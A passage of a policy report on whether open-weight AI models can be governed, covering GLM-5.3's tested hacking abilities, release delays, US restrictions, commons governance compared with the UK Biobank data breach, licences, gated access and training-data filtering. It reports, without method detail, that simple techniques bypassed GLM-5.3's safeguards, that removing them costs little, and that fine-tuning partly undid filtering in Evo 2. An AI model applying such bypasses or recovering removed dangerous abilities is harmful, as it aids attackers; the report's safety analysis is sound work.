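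*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's scores on two tests. One required a complete exploit of a known bug in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The other had 100 tasks in which the model had to take full control of a program from an open-source project. GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

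An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Warso's comparison to a laboratory manual fits this case poorly, because the reader of a manual has to do all the work.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

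Anthropic ran every test in a sandbox, a sealed environment with targets built only for the tests, so it didn't measure how GLM-5.3 would do against a company whose staff were watching the network. Both models failed at most of what they tried. Anthropic was also comparing a competitor's safeguards with its own, and it has money at stake because it sells closed models, and a business that downloads GLM-5.3 may not need one. In late October, *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had filed to go public.

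Still, others found much the same. CAISI had already assessed the model, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, mentions Anthropic's financial motive but agrees with its warning. The finding about what GLM-5.3 can do looks solid, but it is harder to say how much the model helps criminals.

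Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, published a rebuttal in October. More than a month after the weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked. A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, called "Black October", followed. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the rebuttal but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for the expensive upheaval ahead.

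Lambert's best point is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to the page. Skilled attackers may not have gained much, because researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June. People with less skill probably gain more from a model that needs an hour of attention.

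Open models also help defenders. *when guardrails go wrong*, a column from the online school DeepLearning.AI, cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a case where open models made defence easier. Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Lambert, wrote at the end of October that there had been no major damage because well-meaning security testers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, though he didn't expect this to last.

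Two months is a short time for damage to appear, and victims don't always notice or report a theft. Closed models find bugs too, so it would also be hard to show that GLM-5.3 was used to find a particular flaw or commit a particular theft. For now there is good evidence that the model can do dangerous things and little evidence that it has led to disaster. This counts against the more dramatic predictions, but it doesn't show that the next release will be harmless. It also has no bearing on biological weapons, which defenders can't stop with a software patch.

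### What a few months' delay buys

A company that withholds its model delays everyone else's access to the same abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI also put GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking, and six months behind overall.

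The Mythos case gives some idea of how much such a delay helps. Less than five months passed between Anthropic's announcement in April and the end of Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 in late August. In that time, the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. jyn says the hard part, getting the fixes installed, remains. But a delay is clearly useful when defenders have the model and attackers don't. Defenders would have achieved far less in those months if Anthropic had kept Mythos entirely to itself.

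Uren (2026), by contrast, argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* from a June warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The agencies said AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren reads the warning as an admission that nobody can restrict these abilities to well-behaved users any longer. That is true of the abilities open models already have, but when a stronger closed model appears, its developer must again decide whether to restrict access, with another few months to gain or lose.

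Selling access to a closed model may shorten the delay. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected Z.ai of building GLM-5.2 partly by distillation, that is, by training it on answers from two closed American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion remains unproven. If it is correct, others can copy much of a model's capability through paid access, even when its weights stay secret.

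### Whom an American restriction would bind

On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicised an open letter in which 35 companies warned Washington not to over-restrict open models. Microsoft, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla were among those that signed it. Nvidia sells chips both to people who run open models and to the closed laboratories, so it, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest in this dispute.

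Krikorian presents the letter as part of a contest in which the United States is betting on control and China is betting on spreading its technology. This is partly right. In June the US government put an export restriction on Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, called the restriction an effective ban. But the government could restrict Fable 5 because it is a closed model and one American company controlled access to it. While the industry was still absorbing the news, Z.ai gave its subscribers GLM-5.2 and published the weights three days later.

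Some American politicians also support open models, even as they warn about Chinese ones. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which falls well short of a ban, and they want the United States to build its own open models.

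The chairs' proposal could work against the problem that worries them, American businesses depending on Chinese models, because the government knows who its contractors are and can check what software they run. Seger and colleagues worry instead about strangers misusing a model from any country. A rule about federal contracts would not stop a criminal who has already downloaded GLM-5.3.

A ban on publishing weights would not stop that criminal either. Krikorian has a strong argument here, because the ban would bind American developers while Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the French company Mistral could keep publishing, so people who wanted an open model would download a foreign one. The government could also order American websites and cloud companies to stop hosting dangerous models. Casper and colleagues think that withdrawing a model from service can make it much less accessible,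 even though existing copies survive, but this would deter casual users more than determined ones. To keep a dangerous model's weights from getting out, the US government would need the cooperation of the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models, and so far Z.ai has volunteered only a two-week delay.

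## Can a released model be governed as a commons?

If governments can't stop a published model from spreading, its users might govern it themselves, as herders have governed shared pastures. Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles can be used to check whether this is possible. The table below applies them to an open-weight model that anyone may download without conditions, and to UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers and shares it with approved researchers. The ratings are this report's own, and some are debatable.

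| Principle | Unrestricted open-weight release | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | Not met: the files are well defined, but anyone may use them | Met on paper: it vets researchers, and their institutions sign a contract |
| 2. Rules that fit conditions and contributions | Not met: users owe nothing | Met: users pay the cost of access and return their results |
| 3. A say in the rules | Not met: users control only their own copies | Partly met: participants and researchers advise, but the charity decides |
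| 4. Monitoring | Not met: a host can count downloads but can't see use | Partly met: it has several checks, which missed a serious breach |
| 5. Graduated penalties | Not met: there is no access to withdraw | Mostly met: penalties run from withholding new data to a ban |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | Barely met: users have online forums and the courts | Partly met: the charity handles complaints about itself |
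| 7. Freedom from outside interference | Partly met: governments mostly allow releases, but users have no organisation to recognise | Mostly met: it makes its own rules, though the government can step in |
| 8. Layers of organisation | Not met: hosts and developers each set separate rules | Met: projects sit within institutions, under the charity's committees and outside regulators |

### What UK Biobank can and can't enforce

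Under its *Access Procedures* (2022), UK Biobank rations blood and other samples because each test uses some up, while any number of researchers may work on the same data, which don't run out. It restricts access to the data because it promised the volunteers confidentiality and health research in the public interest.

In April 2026 people got past those restrictions. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed the charity that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, an Alibaba marketplace. Staff examined more than 160 listings. Most offered consulting or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, without their names. In two cases, the hospital responsible said an unregistered person had used a registered colleague's account. Alibaba removed the listings, and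 UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

UK Biobank required institutions to declare every year that they were following the contract, its staff compared published papers with the approved projects, and an outside firm searched the internet for stray data. None of these checks caught the sellers, and an independent expert concluded that the charity might not have known about the listings without the email. The monitoring that worked was the kind Ostrom described, in which users monitor one another.

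How the UK Biobank data got out matters even more for AI models. From 2012 to 2024, researchers downloaded the data to their own computers and promised to delete it when their projects ended. UK Biobank then moved nearly all new work onto its own online platform, where researchers could analyse the records but were supposed to take away only their results. The sellers got participants' records out in files labelled as results, which nobody checked. The older downloads are a bigger problem, because about 700 of the roughly 1,500 institutions that had been free to make them had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies.

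UK Biobank is in nearly the same position with those old copies as a developer that has published its weights. It has the advantage of knowing who signed the contract and being able to audit them, but it can't delete a file from a hospital's computer.

UK Biobank can withhold access to everything else. Its user contract (UK Biobank, 2022) allows it to end an agreement immediately and demand that the user return or destroy the data, and it has banned the institutions it linked to the sales. In *UKB-RAP*, a notice about reopening the platform, UK Biobank said it would readmit only researchers and institutions that had met their duties on training, annual reports and deletion. An institution that ignored earlier reminders now has a strong reason to respond. The developer of an unrestricted model has no comparable leverage over someone who already has everything they want.

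This control seriously disrupted honest users' work. UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, which stopped analyses mid-run and threatened students' thesis deadlines. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that, as of 22 October, a security firm had approved the platform but UK Biobank was still waiting for official permission to reopen it.

### When the harm falls on other people

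Overgrazing hurts the herders themselves. In the earlier example, an extra cow costs the owner's nine neighbours a total of 135, so they have good reason to pay somebody to watch the field. Misuse of a model, by contrast, mostly hurts people outside any community of users.

Suppose one user runs a scam that costs the public $150, of which only $3 falls on the model's other users. If catching the scammer costs $50 and prevents the whole loss, society gains $100, but users who paid for it would end up $47 worse off. Users have a financial reason to police one another only when it costs less than their own share of the harm, even though society benefits whenever it costs less than the total harm. The users of a shared pasture bear most of the harm from its misuse, but the users of a model that millions of people run bear only a small fraction.

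Some users care whether strangers are harmed, and a scandal could bring restrictions that affect all users. But one user's vigilance does little to prevent a scandal, and even a user who spots a scammer can't take the model away.

UK Biobank faces the same problem, because a leak mainly hurts participants rather than the researchers who handle their data. It deals with this partly by giving participants a voice. They have an advisory group, and two of them spoke to the committee investigating the breach. Participants can also withdraw from future research, and 158 had confirmed that they were doing so by 22 May. The closure meant that the breach harmed researchers too, but it was a blunt measure, since nearly all of them had done nothing wrong. A model's developers could give outsiders a similar voice before release, but after release nobody can close the model to its users.

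### What a community can still control

The best reply is that a model is also a continuing project. People choose the training data, run the computers, write the tests, fix faults and decide whether to publish the next version. A community can exclude people from this work, so Ostrom's principles apply much more easily to it.

Garrido-Merchán describes federated learning, which lets hospitals train a model together without sharing patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a coordinator averages into a common model. The hospitals can agree on what to train and who may join. They can also expel a member that sends corrupted changes, but expulsion is their only penalty, so they can't start with a milder one as Ostrom advised.

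Tests are another good candidate for governance as a commons, because they can be used up. Once a model has trained on a test's questions, a high score may show only that it has memorised the answers. A community that writes tests has reason to keep some questions private, limit who sees them and retire the ones that leak.

A community that controls later versions of a model has some influence over people who already have the current one. A company that wants next year's improvements may follow the rules to stay in the project, but a criminal who is satisfied with the current version has no reason to. Control over later versions therefore helps a community govern upkeep and decisions about the future, but does little about misuse of a model that has already been released.

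Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy makes a similar distinction. It crosses five layers of AI (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with Ostrom's eight principles, giving 40 boxes for classifying institutions. In the model layer, Garrido-Merchán arranges releases along a spectrum. At one end, a company keeps the weights and sells access. A gated release is next and resembles a club, because approved members get the weights on agreed terms. Publishing the weights for everyone creates open access. The far end is a governed commons, which exists only if a community also looks after the data, computing power and documentation behind the model.

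His main example is BLOOM, a large multilingual language model that the open scientific collaboration BigScience trained on a public supercomputer and released in 2022. Garrido-Merchán rates projects of this kind as strong on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring. That rating is fair for how BLOOM was built, since the project had known participants and shared decisions, but it is much less convincing for the published weights, which strangers can run without joining anything.

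Garrido-Merchán worries mostly that companies will take a shared resource back under private control, and argues that a commons lasts better when it covers several layers at once. He gives safety much less attention, relying on a 2024 paper that found little evidence that open models added to the most-discussed kinds of misuse. That paper was written well before anyone could download GLM-5.3. He acknowledges that graduated penalties are among the least developed parts of any AI commons, though he calls his ratings "a map, not a measurement".

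### Licences that forbid some uses

BigScience tried to keep some control over BLOOM through its licence, the first widely known Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Anyone may download, change and share the model, but the licence prohibits a list of uses, including giving medical advice and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime. People who pass the model on must impose the same restrictions on recipients. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, although this is impossible for a copy on a disconnected computer.

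To enforce its licence terms, BigScience would have to discover the misuse, identify the user and persuade a court that the licence binds that person. The last step is uncertain because the copyright status of weights is unsettled. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. Meta's licence prohibited this, but Meta had no practical way to stop them.

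A RAIL licence still has some effect after a model is released. Hospitals and banks have lawyers and reputations, and many will obey terms that a scammer would ignore, so the licence mainly restrains the users who worry safety researchers least. It also makes the model less open. The licence doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and a clinic that wants to build a careful medical adviser has to choose another model. Garrido-Merchán hopes that such licences can turn people who only take from the commons into contributors, but BLOOM's licence requires users to pass on its restrictions, not to share improvements or help maintain the model.

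### Gated access and tiered release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would base how openly a model is released on evidence about its safety. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model crossed an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it. Others might use it in a sandbox, running it on somebody else's computers without getting the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open release.

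They offer UK Biobank as an example of how to restrict access to trusted users. The anonymous email arrived nine months after the date on their paper. The breach shows that approved downloads and sandboxes provide very different kinds of protection, though it doesn't refute their proposal. Like UK Biobank's earlier users, a verified researcher with a copy of the weights is restricted only by a contract. Working in a sandbox, as users of the new platform do, adds technical controls.

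Downloads are riskier for weights than for most health data, because one leak can amount to a full release. Suppose each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* users, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 users and 63% for 1,000. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

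Sandboxes leave the provider in control, as any hosted service does, but they limit research that involves changing the weights and are expensive to run. UK Biobank estimated that checking every file leaving its platform by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It also found that a researcher might train a model on participants' records, take the weights off the platform and get the model to reproduce some of the records. The same could happen with any gated collection, so a community that guards its data also has to guard the models trained on it.

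Tiers also require somebody to set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead, with help from specialists in fields such as biology, because developers now decide for themselves. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as possibly helpful for making weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek took far fewer precautions when it published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher on general tests. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those tests don't measure the danger Anthropic flagged, but the contrast shows how much two developers' standards can differ.

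The system can't control a model in the open tier after its release, so an assessor who puts a model there by mistake can't move it later. The drawback of the other tiers is that most people never get the weights, including many of the small companies and poorer countries that open models are supposed to help. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge this, and think restricting access may sometimes be the safest course.

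### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Licences and gates are meant to control the people who use a model. A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous, whoever uses it, by removing some material from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing material that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The researchers filtered the training text in two steps. A program first flagged documents containing terms from a list, and a small language model then classified whether they were about dangerous biology. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers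 found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. An attacker would need a large collection of such text, which might already be enough without the model.

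Filtering training data is particularly well suited to open weights because it is the only proposal here that keeps working without anyone to enforce it. But when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the missing information, as a search tool might, the model could use it. Their models were also small, and multiple-choice questions only roughly measure the ability to build a weapon.

A later test on a different kind of model was less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, which is trained on DNA instead of text, had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the model on the sequences of 110 viruses that infect humans. It got better at predicting the sequences of viruses it had not been trained on, though on one harder task it did only a little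 better than guessing. Leaving out virus sequences protects a model less when an attacker can easily find them in public databases and fine-tune the model on them.

Filtering does little to limit access, since anyone can still download the model, but it gives vaccine researchers a tool with less information about their subject. It would also be hard to apply to hacking, because a model finds flaws in software with much the same skills it uses to write and repair code. A developer can't remove those skills and still have a useful programming model.

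### What Apertus lets people decide

Apertus shows how much a public project can govern before release. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, the larger with 70 billion weights. They published the training code, saved versions from partway through training, and the means to reconstruct the training data.

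The team made many of the choices that Open Future wants communities to make. Their training data covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. When a website's owner had asked AI crawlers to stay away, they also removed pages collected before the request. They wrote a charter of values, based on Swiss political traditions, to guide the model's answers on contested questions. Because so much of the work is public, outsiders can check whether the team did what it said, and a group that dislikes one of these choices can change it and train the model again.

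In practice, few groups could afford to train their own version. The Swiss team used as many as 4,096 graphics chips at once, so most critics will have to persuade the institutions behind the model instead of replacing them. Publishing everything gives people the information they need to take part in decisions but doesn't give them a vote, and the universities and the supercomputing centre still decide what goes into the next version.

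They have much less say over copies of the current one. Somebody may ask the team to delete personal information that the model learned, but the team can't remove it from weights on other people's computers. Instead it offers a filter that blocks such information from the model's answers, and advises users to download an updated filter every six months. A conscientious hospital probably will, but the team can't make anyone else do it or find out who hasn't.
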